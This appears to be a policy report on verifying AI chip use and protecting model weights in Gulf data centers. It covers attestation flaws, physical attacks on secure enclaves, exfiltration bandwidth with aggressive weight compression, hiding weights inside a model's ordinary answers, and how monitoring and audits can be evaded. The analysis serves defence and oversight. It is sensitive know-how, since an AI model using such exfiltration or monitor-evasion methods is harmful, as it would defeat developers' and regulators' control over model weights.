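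The more often the host sends a fingerprint of its log, the less time it has to rewrite entries first. If it sends one every midnight, it has up to a day, and if it sends one every minute, it has up to a minute. A host could also keep two versions of the log and send the fingerprint of one to BIS and of the other to a model developer. BIS and the developer would notice only if they compared fingerprints.

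The fingerprint also doesn't contain the log, so if the host destroys the original, outsiders can prove that it existed but cannot read it. Sending full copies abroad solves this but shows foreigners the names of customers and guards. Encrypting the copies hides the names, but outsiders then need the host to hand over the key when an investigation begins.

### A perfect log of one door

Signatures and hashes are computed from log entries, so they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. A badge reader can partly address this by numbering its entries and sending a signed "nothing to report" message every minute. Outsiders would then notice if somebody switched the reader off, but not if a door never had one.

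A host's data hall might have two entrances. The front door has a badge reader that signs each log entry and chains it to the previous one, and the host sends the latest hash to BIS every minute. The loading dock has an ordinary lock and no log. After a year, BIS has tens of thousands of log entries that all pass verification, but no record of who used the loading dock.

If a contractor enters through the front door and leaves by the loading dock, the front-door log shows an entry with no exit, which a careful auditor would ask about. If he uses the dock both ways, the log records neither him nor any server he takes out. An auditor could not discover the dock by analyzing the log, but could find it in minutes by walking around the building.

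Customers normally sign in through a portal, which logs them. Administrators can usually also reach a server through a separate management network, which works even when the machine's main operating system is off, and a technician can plug in a keyboard. A host could hand over every portal sign-in and omit all records from the management network without falsifying an entry. To judge whether the logs are complete, an auditor therefore needs a list, from someone other than the host, of every way to access the servers.

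### Remote attestation

Attestation attacks part of this problem, because it can show what software a machine is running and not only which machine it is. Suppose an American developer wants to know whether a server in Abu Dhabi is running an unmodified logging program:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique private key in the processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads. This is the measurement.
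3. The developer sends the server a random number that nobody has used before, called the challenge.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, its own security version and the challenge.
5. The developer checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurement and the version with the values that a sound machine should give.

The challenge stops the host from replaying a report it saved before it changed the software. The developer must keep the expected values up to date. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a notice about a flaw, lists a minimum security version for each type of processor, such as 28 for the EPYC 9004 series and 5 for the newer EPYC 9005. AMD released the 9004 fix on 15 December 2025. Soon afterwards, a developer with a current list should have rejected reports from unchanged servers that had passed the week before.

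The developer has to trust somebody or something at nearly every step:

| Step | What the developer must trust | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | The manufacturer, and the chip's ability to keep the key secret | Anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports |
| Measurement | The built-in code that calculates the hash | Altered software passes as the original |
| Challenge | The developer's own source of random numbers | The host predicts the number and prepares a report in advance |
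| Signed report | That the machine signing the report is also the one receiving the data | A sound machine signs while another does the work |
| Comparison | Whoever reviewed the software and published its expected values | A program with a back door passes because its hash is on the list |

If G42 supplied both the logging program and its expected hash, a match with the running program's hash would prove only that G42 was running the program it had chosen. Independent engineers would have to read the source code and calculate the expected hash themselves.

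There is also evidence that the signed report is weaker than its users assumed. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. The researchers found that a client can verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a different, compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects products including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. The protocol's designers had focused on whether the software was intact, not where the server was. Timing the replies, as location checks do, might expose a relay to another country but not a relay to a machine in the next room.

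Attestation is the closest that cryptography comes to showing that a log is complete. If an attested program is the only way to start a job on a server, and it sends a log entry abroad before each job begins, the log should contain every job run on that server. But this holds only for servers that the outsider knows about and checks, and the host can run anything on the others. The measurement is also usually taken when the software loads, so it may not reflect a later intrusion.

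### When the host controls the building

Cloud companies sell attestation largely as protection against a rogue administrator, who has software access to the servers and may be in another city. The host of a data center in the Gulf also has physical access, so its staff can open a server and work on it undisturbed for as long as they need.

A host that controls the power supply can cut it and claim a fault. The cut stops the badge readers, cameras and servers together, and nobody abroad can tell whether it was deliberate. The host can't alter signed records without invalidating the signatures, but it can withhold them and blame a damaged network cable. It also decides where its cameras point. If all of these systems stop recording for twenty minutes, the logs will show the gap accurately but not what happened during it. Outsiders would do well to agree beforehand on a consequence for gaps,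 such as an inspection within a day. Some of these inspections would find nothing, because honest operators have power cuts too.

The cryptography also depends on physical security. Intel and AMD processors can run a program in a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, which encrypts memory much as Nvidia's confidential computing does. Since the autumn of 2025, academic researchers have published a series of physical attacks on these enclaves. Intel confirmed that the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, could expose attestation keys on one of its enclave designs. Both affected only servers with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that a third, TEE.fail, works on current Intel and AMD machines, and that the stolen keys can also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs.

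In 2026 researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed another attack, DDRop. Using equipment that cost less than $200, they took full control of protected machines on Intel's newer design and forged attestations, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD. The weakness is in the hardware, so a simple software patch is not feasible.

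TEE.fail and DDRop were laboratory demonstrations, not evidence that anyone has done the same in a working data center. They seem to have exposed keys in Intel and AMD processors but not in Nvidia's GPUs, so they do not directly break location checks that use the GPU's own key. Both attacks require physical access to a server and control over its software. A host's technicians have both as part of their job, but a burglar or hacker rarely would. With a stolen key, the host could produce a valid report from a machine running software other than what the report lists.

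The chip makers mostly replied that they had never promised protection against these physical attacks. Intel pointed to a 2021 paper that set the limits of its memory encryption, and did not plan to enter the first two attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It said an optional integrity check in its newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the TEE.fail attack did not change its position. AMD planned no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks were out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, AMD released updates in December 2025 against a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope, according to *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

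In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. Intel has the stronger argument about what its technical documents promised, but Schneier has a point that customers want enclaves so they can run programs on machines in other people's buildings. The dispute matters little to a developer with a server in Abu Dhabi, because neither company claims that attestation will stay reliable if someone is free to tamper with the hardware.

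Intel advises anyone relying on a machine to find out how well its owner protects it physically. An owner can use the certificates it holds for its machines to show which ones it controls. An outsider could record the certificates of the servers in a locked and monitored cage, and reject reports from any other server. This check would still depend on who guards the cage.

A longer-term answer is a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, whose enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart, who describe this design, thought in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and that engineers could fit it to existing chips. They also argue that more access, such as physical inspections, can often make up for technology that does not exist yet.

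### What improves matters

The most useful change is for outsiders to own some of the sensors. A camera or door sensor that belongs to an American auditor, with its own battery and connection abroad, keeps working when the host cuts the power. Avellar and Grunewald want the auditor to control the encrypted video stream during remote inspections. They also suggest using the laser curtain from nuclear inspections, in which laser scanners and cameras together watch a boundary around guarded items. A boundary around the racks covers every entrance, including the unlogged loading dock and any doors nobody mentioned, and an intruder would have to fool both kinds of sensor. The host can still refuse to admit the equipment, and the state can refuse a licence for the connection.

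Sending records abroad as they are created gives the host less time to alter them and preserves copies in case of a later order to destroy the evidence. It does not help with events that were never recorded.

To check a host's logs, outsiders need measurements the host does not control, and electricity use is the most promising. Suppose the logs show 300 GPU servers busy and 200 idle. If a busy server draws 10 kilowatts and an idle one 2, the servers should use 3.4 megawatts, or about 4.4 with 30% added for cooling and other overheads. If the meter reads 5.5 megawatts, about 104 of the "idle" servers are probably working. At eight GPUs each, they would hold about 830. If those are H100s, that is enough to put a hidden Chinese customer above BIS's threshold.

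Power metering is imprecise, and a 5% error in the reading could hide about 26 servers. Someone other than the host has to own the meter, and a generator on site could supply power that the meter doesn't record. Power readings also show that the machines were busy but not what they were doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work by its power use when a state is trying to disguise it, though inspectors with temporary access to the code might be able to.

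Network records can also help check the host's logs. A remote customer has to exchange data with the building, so a carrier outside the host country may see steady traffic with an address that matches nobody in the logs, even if the data is encrypted. A host could disguise the destination by relaying the data through a legitimate customer, so a match between logs and traffic is weaker evidence than a mismatch.

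Scher and Thiergart also propose checking the entries themselves. A data center would declare all its chips' work, and a verifier would rerun a sample of the declared jobs in another data center that both sides trusted. If the results matched and the declared jobs used nearly all the available chip-hours, little capacity would be left for secret work. It would be difficult to find a data center that both sides trust with the customer's code.

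Inspectors who visit unannounced may catch an unrecorded event as it happens. They can also test whether the logs are complete by opening each door, signing in by each route, noting the times, and then asking for the logs and checking for missing entries. Customers can do a similar test without a visit by comparing their own sign-ins with the host's record. These tests mainly expose carelessness, because a host that hides only one customer would still record the inspector's door openings correctly.

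### G42's promised continuous reporting

G42's assurance framework includes a continuous overview of American chips, which the company calls a common operating picture. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in February 2026 that it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was improperly accessing G42's clusters in the UAE, according to The National (2026). He also called it a voluntary pilot.

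It is hard to tell how much of the system exists. G42 announced its intention in February. After the US and UAE governments met in March, the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which dates from July or later, describes G42 as "piloting" it. The State Department also called G42's Regulated Technology Environment "already operational", which is some support from outside the company but weaker evidence than a test result.

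If G42 builds the system as described, it would probably do well on authenticity, because G42 plans to track work cryptographically. Integrity depends on whether US partners receive and store the records. The embassy promises them "real-time, verifiable visibility", but the public descriptions don't say whether they will keep copies. G42 couldn't rewrite copies that the partners hold. If the partners only view a screen supplied by G42's servers, they would have no records of their own to compare with later versions.

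The main weakness is that G42's view of its chips could be accurate but incomplete. Helberg spoke of the clusters that G42 owns and uses in the UAE, while G42 promised a view of the chips "deployed within its environment". That view might omit a server that G42 kept somewhere else, or chips that it left out of the environment. BIS could look for such gaps by checking the view against the serial numbers of the chips that Nvidia and the server makers delivered. In its announcement, G42 also offered no sensors owned by outsiders, independent power or network readings, or surprise visits. It did offer "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which sounds like arranged contact.

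Because G42 compiles the log itself, the system would be more useful against a corrupt employee than against the Emirati state, which could order the company to leave something out. G42 could also drop the framework, which is voluntary, unless BIS made it a condition of renewing the company's approval in 2027.

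## Why no one can prove that weights were not copied

An inspector cannot prove to a developer whose model runs in an Abu Dhabi data center that nobody has copied the weights. A search can find no copy even when one exists. Better tools or a more cooperative host would not help, because the difficulty comes from how digital files work.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged.
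2. A copy of the weights is small enough to hide almost anywhere.
3. An inspection covers only the places that the inspectors examine.

If someone has had enough access and time to copy the weights, it follows that no later inspection can show that no copy exists.

Copying model weights doesn't leave the usual evidence of theft, because the original file keeps the same contents and hash. Reading the file isn't suspicious either, because a server reads it from storage whenever it loads the model. The operating system can log which program opened the file, but a technician who moves the drive to another computer bypasses that log.

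The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. A large model takes up about a terabyte, and a terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

If inspectors searched every server, desk and locker on the campus and found nothing, they would know only that any copy was somewhere else that day. A thief could also encrypt the copy, so inspectors who found the right drive would see only random-looking data.

None of this shows that a copy exists or is likely to. A host may have good reasons not to steal the weights. Those reasons are grounds for trust, but an inspector can't confirm them by searching.

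### Uranium and warhead designs

Inspectors can check physical goods more easily. If someone takes ten kilograms of enriched uranium from a store, the remaining stock weighs ten kilograms less, and a sample count can reveal that a diverted server is missing.

Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in 2003. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, says the agency verified that Libya had not diverted any declared nuclear material. But the Khan network had also sold Libya documents on how to design and build a warhead, and the agency could promise only to keep investigating those. It noted that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to spread, and called this "a matter of serious concern".

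The IAEA also graded its conclusions in a way that would suit an auditor of weights. It called a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings when the available information supported it, and "not inconsistent" when there was too little information to confirm it. If a search finds no copy of a model, the auditor can only call a claim that the weights were not copied "not inconsistent" with the findings.

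Switzerland had a similar problem. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from the Tinners, a family of engineers who worked with Khan. The files included warhead designs that were smaller and more advanced than the one in Libya, according to *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright 2008). A senior IAEA official doubted that the Tinners were the only people who had the designs, and asked how authorities could recover them without knowing who held them. Investigators reportedly also found a design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*.

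Swiss officials destroyed the Tinner files in 2007 on the cabinet's orders. At the end of 2008 the federal prosecutor's office found copies in its own archives, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. Officials destroyed those too, under IAEA supervision, after the court case ended. The Swiss government wanted the designs gone and controlled the building, yet it did not know about its own copies. An honest operator in the Gulf could just as easily overlook a backup of a model.

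### Size and bandwidth

Weights differ from the Tinner files in one way that helps the defender: they are about a thousand times larger. A model with a trillion parameters, as engineers call the individual weights, takes up one terabyte if each parameter takes one byte. A byte is eight bits and network speeds are in bits per second, so

time to send = 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ speed of the link

Compressed weights take less time to copy out of a data center. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed weights much further than companies normally do. Companies need a compressed model to run well immediately, but a thief can repair a damaged copy later by retraining it. The researchers shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, about a sixteenth of its original size. After they retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01%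 of its original training data, its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam was only 1.6% lower.

| Route | Speed | One byte per parameter | 1.15 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast portable drive | 8 gigabits a second | 17 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Ordinary data center link | 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Good home connection | 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3 hours |
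| Tightly capped link | 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 13 days |

The last column assumes that a trillion-parameter model would compress as well as a tiny one, which nobody has demonstrated. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, and suggest that a reduction of 100 times or more may be possible. They based that figure on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on tests of a repaired model. Their 7-billion-parameter model, which they shrank to 1.52 bits per parameter and retrained much less, answered only 48.5% of the exam questions correctly. But a state that had stolen a valuable model could pay for a lot of retraining, so a developer should not assume that the compressed copy would be at least a terabyte.

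A slower theft gives the defender more chances to notice. In the researchers' model, a theft that lasts *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *p* is the chance of detection each day. If *p* is 1%, a 93-day theft succeeds 39% of the time and a 13-day theft succeeds 87% of the time.

### Showing that nobody had the opportunity

The best reply to the argument is that an outsider doesn't need to search for a copy if nobody ever had a chance to make one. A developer could try to show that nobody did with encryption, a cap on outgoing traffic, and unbroken custody of the hardware.

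The developer can encrypt the weights before sending them to Abu Dhabi and keep the key in the United States, so that a stolen drive holds only useless data. But a chip can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the developer has to release the key whenever the model starts. It can restrict the key to machines that pass attestation, but physical attacks on such machines have already exposed secrets in the laboratory. The key is also only about 32 bytes long. If the host has secretly kept the encrypted file and later obtains the key, the size of the weights no longer protects them.

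A cap on traffic works better for text services than for images, voice or video. Scher and Thiergart propose small groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and a slow link to the outside. This is meant to stop distant groups from jointly training a model while still letting each one answer questions in text, but the slow link would also delay a thief. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user generates ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes. One megabit a second could therefore serve about 360,000 users if they spread their requests evenly over the day. Images, voice and video need far more capacity, and a cap high enough for them would also let a thief copy weights faster.

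The cap also has to cover the whole building. If 10,000 servers each had a limit of one megabit a second, together they could send out a terabyte in 13 minutes.

A thief can also hide weights inside the traffic that the cap permits. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a hacked server that conceals pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers to users, for instance through its choice of words. Their defence has four steps:

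1. A separate server logs every question and answer, along with the seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. An isolated machine reruns a random sample of the questions with the same model and seed.
3. The machine checks whether an honest run would plausibly have produced each token of the logged answer.
4. Security staff investigate large discrepancies.

Honest reruns of a model differ slightly because chips round numbers in different ways, and a careful thief can hide data only in those differences. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable. With a one-terabyte model and about a terabyte of traffic a day, the thief could copy less than 5 gigabytes a day, so the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. The thief may have little use for the model by then. But if the thief could also compress the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter,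 they would take up about 144 gigabytes, and the theft would take about a month.

The scheme is promising against hackers. But Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody steals the hardware or leaks data through a side channel, such as the timing of replies, and that the checking machine and the logs can be trusted. A Gulf host that ran the building and the logging could undermine each of these assumptions. The developer would do better to check the answers on its own machines in another country.

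Another recent proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is to record everything that crosses the link between a data center and the outside world, without needing a processor that both sides trust. This suits a host and a foreign developer who distrust each other's hardware. However, the recording would miss weights that someone copied to a drive and carried out of the building.

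Custody has to cover the drives, so someone independent of the host would watch every person and device that enters or leaves the data center, from the day the weights arrive until the last device that held them is destroyed.

These measures turn "nobody copied the weights" into a narrower, conditional claim: nobody copied them in readable form at this site, provided that

1. the weights arrived encrypted, and the key went only to machines the developer had checked;
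2. nobody with physical access extracted the key or the weights from those machines;
3. the developer knew of every data link out of the building, and none carried enough unexplained data to contain the weights;
4. independent custody was unbroken;
5. the people and equipment responsible for the checks were honest.

An outsider can gather evidence on each condition, which makes this claim much more useful than a promise. But if each of the five conditions independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 77%. The chance that nobody copied the weights is higher, because a broken condition only creates an opportunity to copy them. The condition about physical access is the weakest when the host is the adversary. The claim also covers only one site, and thieves could take the same weights from the developer's own offices.

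Meeting all five conditions would make theft very difficult for a smuggler or a corrupt technician. A host state with its own engineers would have a much better chance of succeeding, and the developer might never know that a condition had failed.

### Proofs of erasure

When a contract ends, a developer might ask the host to prove that it has deleted the weights, but cryptographers have concluded that no one can prove this for ordinary data. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encrypted data to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened has given up its contents, even if the key later becomes public, whereas someone who returns an encrypted file can keep an identical copy. A deletion certificate therefore shows at most that the host has deleted one copy, as *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion*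 (2020) points out.

Quantum information is an exception because nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the recipient proves deletion with a measurement that destroys the information needed to decrypt the message. In *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, Kalai and Raizes (2026) extended the idea so that a customer with an ordinary computer can store encrypted data on somebody else's quantum computer, and then check or delete it. They also offer a "proof of no intrusion", which lets the customer test, without destroying the data, whether it has leaked to a third party. The security of their scheme rests on the assumption that a particular mathematical problem is hard even for quantum computers.

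That is almost exactly the proof a developer wants, but it would not work for a model in use. One obstacle is that the host would need a quantum computer that could store these states reliably for months. The developer could reduce the number of states by using them to protect only the short key to the weights.

The other, more basic obstacle is that the recipient must not have the key before producing the certificate, as Broadbent and Islam note. Otherwise, the recipient could read the message and still give a convincing proof of deletion. A data center has to decrypt a model's weights before running it, and the decrypted weights are ordinary data that anyone with access can copy. The method could protect an encrypted backup that nobody has opened, but it could protect a running model only if the chips could calculate on weights that stayed encrypted throughout. Kalai and Raizes cover a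 form of encryption that allows this, but it is still far too slow for large models.

Proofs of erasure also exist for ordinary computers, but their purpose is more modest. For example, a verifier can send a device enough random data to fill its whole memory and ask for a hash of that data. If the device answers correctly and has no spare memory, its old contents are gone. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) tested protocols of this kind on low-cost connected devices and found them feasible, though slow devices could need several seconds. A developer could use a similar test on a server before it leaves the building, but the result would cover only that server's memory.

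### Marks that identify a stolen model

A developer may be able to recognise a copy of its weights even if it cannot prove that none exists. Some researchers add a mark to the weights, while others look for a fingerprint the weights already contain.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences against theft over a network: making weights harder to compress, altering them over time to make them harder to find, and adding a forensic watermark. They judged the watermark the most promising because it was cheap and reasonably robust. A developer could put a different watermark in the copy at each site, so that it could trace a stolen copy to the site it came from.

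*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) describes a way to identify a model without adding a mark to it. The method calculates a fingerprint from the parts of the model that determine which earlier words matter for the next one, using mathematical properties that survive many alterations. In tests, the fingerprint still identified models after further training, removal of some weights, and storage at lower precision. But an investigator needs the suspect weights to calculate it, and a thief who runs the model in a private data center will not hand them over.

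*EverTracer* (2025) describes a way to test a suspect model without access to its weights. The developer trains its own model to memorise some private data, then checks the suspect model for signs that it memorised the same data. The check requires the suspect model's answers and some of its output probabilities, and many services don't disclose those probabilities.

Thieves can also try to remove the marks, often without knowing which mark a model carries, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025). In one technique, the thief gives the model only the marker that opens a text, which can make it reproduce what it has memorised. Developers have mostly tested marks against mild changes, such as a little extra training. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found no systematic study of whether marks survive when the party running the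 model is hostile, and it tests attacks on several popular schemes. Claims of robustness that predate such tests deserve little weight for a developer worried about a state.

Even an indelible mark cannot prove that no theft occurred, because the developer can check for it only in copies it finds. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone copied its model and, if so, a 20% chance that it would recognise the copy in use within a year. If a year passes without a sighting, the chance of theft falls only to about 8%. The developer would not see a copy that an intelligence service used in secret.

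Outsiders could look for the computing instead, since a thief needs chips to run the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests having chips sign certificates of the models they run. This could expose stolen weights on declared chips but would miss an undeclared cluster. For undeclared clusters, it proposes tamper-proof chips that refuse forbidden work, but Gulf data centers do not yet have such chips.

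### Gaps in custody

Unbroken custody is the condition most likely to fail for innocent reasons, because even a well-run data center sends equipment away for repair. Failed drives endanger the weights more than other equipment does, because they keep their data without power and a repair shop may be able to read it. Losing custody of a drive is tolerable if it held only encrypted weights. Otherwise, the developer should insist that staff shred failed drives on site, even if the manufacturer wants them back under warranty.

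A GPU's memory, by contrast, loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the main worry is that a GPU could come back with its board modified to leak the weights later. A signed reply would show that the chip was genuine, but it would not rule out a component added next to it. The developer could treat every returned machine as new and inspect it before releasing a key to it.

War breaks custody on a much larger scale. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another drone damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The guards, fences and cameras meant to keep out intruders are little use against drones.

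A strike can disrupt custody because firefighters, engineers and officials have to enter the building, and cameras and badge readers may have no power. The operator may not be fully in charge either. After the strikes, Amazon had to wait for permission to restore power safely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). More than six months later, a damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for finishing the repairs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

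Large unexplained transfers, which a traffic cap is meant to prevent, would also be hard to spot during an evacuation of data. Amazon advised customers to move their data to other regions, and the UAE relaxed its usual rules to let some organisations send theirs abroad. A developer that always kept a master copy of its weights elsewhere would have no reason to move them out, and could leave the cap in place.

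Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost data permanently. That should not reassure a developer about its weights, because a damaged drive in the rubble can still contain readable pieces of data that its owner cannot recover. The published accounts of the strikes don't mention stolen models, but they show that a Gulf data center can go from normal operation to months of disrupted access within a day.

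A developer that leaves a host country has more control if it acts in the right order. It should withdraw its keys first, because it can do that from home without the host's consent. Then it can delete the files, shred the drives and have an independent observer record each serial number. If relations have broken down, the host may block every step after the first. Even with full cooperation, somebody may have made a backup that the operator has forgotten, as the Swiss prosecutors had.

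A developer is in the strongest position before it moves in. OpenAI was to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September 2026 it had not signed a lease, Hindustan Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter. A developer that has not moved in can still decide to run only older models there and keep its most valuable weights at home.

### What to assume after a gap

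After a gap, a developer can't find out whether there is a copy, so it needs a working assumption. The sensible one depends on the state of the weights at the time:

| Situation during the gap | What the developer should assume |
|---|---|
| Encrypted weights in storage, with no key at the site | The host has the encrypted file, which is harmless while the key stays secret |
| The model running on attested machines | A state could have a readable copy, but an ordinary thief probably does not |
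| Readable weights on a drive | Somebody has a copy |
| Readable weights, but a gap too short to copy them all | Nobody has the whole file, unless earlier gaps allowed them to take the rest |

These are planning assumptions, not accusations. In most cases the host will have done nothing wrong, and a developer that cut off every host after a power failure would soon have nowhere to operate. But even a short gap offers little reassurance, because a fast portable drive can copy a terabyte in 17 minutes.

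A thief who has copied a model's weights can keep running the copy after the developer retires the model, and can train away the safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests. The developer should therefore weigh the drawbacks of retiring the model only against the harm that retirement would still prevent. If the model could help with cyberattacks, warning the government and the companies it might be used against is probably more useful than switching it off.

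Replacing the model does have some benefits. It stops a theft in progress, which matters most if the thief is taking the weights slowly. It also lowers the commercial value of the stolen copy, since customers will prefer the better model. The new model should differ substantially from the old one, because a thief can study the stolen copy at leisure for ways past its safeguards and then try them on the new model.

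The marks also become more useful after a model is retired. While the model is on sale, an unfamiliar service that gives its answers may be run by a paying customer reselling access. Once the developer has withdrawn the model everywhere, a service that still produces new answers with the model's fingerprint is almost certainly running a copy.

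## The independence of auditors and inspectors in the host state

Many checks on a foreign data center rely on one person's signed report. That person watches the drives go into the shredder, chooses the servers to test or reads the customer list, and a model developer in California has to decide whether to believe them. Part of that decision is whether the person's income, visa or freedom depends on anyone who wants a particular answer.

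### Independence, competence and honesty

An auditor is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the result can reward or punish them for it. Six questions help to establish this:

1. Who pays the auditor?
2. Who appoints the auditor, and who can replace them?
3. Who grants the visas and business licences the auditor needs to work in the country?
4. Who can punish the auditor, for example by cancelling a contract or making an arrest?
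5. Who sees the report first, and can they ask for changes?
6. Did the auditor, or a colleague, help design what they are now checking?

Independence is different from competence, the ability to find a violation, and from honesty, the willingness to report it. An embassy clerk may be independent of G42 but unable to tell a GPU server from a replica. A consultant who earns half their income from an operator may still report everything they find. Outsiders cannot observe honesty directly, but they can read an auditor's contract, so they ask about independence instead.

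A shortage of independence also can't be made up with more thorough testing, because

chance that BIS learns of a violation = chance the auditor finds it × chance the auditor reports it

If an auditor tests enough servers to have a 95% chance of finding a dummy, but pressure from the client means the auditor would report it only 60% of the time, BIS has a 57% chance of hearing about it. Testing every server raises that only to 60%. Adding a second auditor would raise the 57% to about 82%, but only if the two decide separately whether to report. If they need the same ministry to renew their visas, both may well stay silent.

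Even an independent auditor often works from documents that the operator supplies. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) advises export control auditors to ask what pressures are on the people who give them information. End-use certificates, for instance, are buyers' statements about themselves, and smugglers will not disclose their plans in them.

### The Shaheen III supercomputer

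The best-documented outside check on American AI chips in the Gulf is at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a research university in Saudi Arabia. Its supercomputer, Shaheen III, includes 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing an H100 GPU. The university took ownership of the chips from HPE, the supercomputer's manufacturer, in October 2025 under BIS licence conditions, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025).

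KAUST's published rules include some of the restrictions. Its *KSL Shaheen HPC Systems Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024), which predates the new chips, bars intelligence and weapons work. It admits the university's own staff and students, organisations from listed tiers of countries, and those that the US government has approved in the current export licence. The user guide, KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU*, restricts access for people travelling in countries under a US arms embargo and requires anyone who wants more than 64 GPUs to justify the request. Outsiders can learn more about the rules at KAUST than at G42 or Humain, but not how strictly the staff apply them.

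The Commerce Department also approved a "third-party security consultant" for the site, the professional services firm Alvarez & Marsal. The firm describes the role in *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a policy paper from July. In its model, the consultant monitors the site continuously, reports to the government and must escalate problems. The firm says that KAUST met the schedules of the manufacturer, BIS and the university's own researchers, partly by extending the duties of a review committee that had existed since 2009. The committee now also screens end uses and covers controls on AI models.

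The firm presents KAUST and G42 as proof that strict checks do not slow an AI project down. It concedes that both had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state, individually negotiated licence conditions and years to plan. Its evidence is mostly about performance, such as Shaheen III's rank of 22nd in the world in June 2026, which does not show whether barred customers could use the machine. Compliance figures, such as how many users the committee had refused or how many discrepancies the consultant had reported, would be more useful, but the firm gives none.

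In a note, the firm discloses a second interest. Before joining Alvarez & Marsal, its team helped design and implement G42's Regulated Technology Environment while at another firm. The firm asks readers to consider this when weighing the analysis, and says the authors should have no special say on conflict-of-interest rules.

The firm was right to make the disclosure, but the paper shows why it was needed. The firm attributes two AI models, Med42 and Jais 2, to G42's assurance framework. According to the dates in its own notes, the models came out in October 2023 and December 2025, before G42 announced the framework in February 2026. G42 may have built them in an earlier version of its secure environment, but the firm does not show this. The firm also says, without citing a BIS document, that BIS has held up G42's system as a model for future licence conditions.

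The firm's earlier work for G42 matters most for its judgments about whether controls are adequate. People who thought a safeguard sufficient in Abu Dhabi will probably think so in Saudi Arabia, and they would repeat any mistake. The earlier work casts little doubt on simple facts, such as whether a serial number matches, because another inspector could check them again. It also does not mean the firm is checking its own designs at KAUST, which is a different institution in a different country. But if BIS wanted an outside audit of G42 before renewing G42's approval in April 2027, this team would be a poor choice because it would be assessing its own work.

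A more serious problem may be that the verifier's role creates a conflict of interest. Alvarez & Marsal recommends that independent verifiers take part "from design through operations". A consultant who helped choose the access controls would be reluctant to tell BIS a year later that the controls had failed. The firm doesn't say who designed the controls at KAUST. BIS could avoid the conflict by having one firm advise and another verify.

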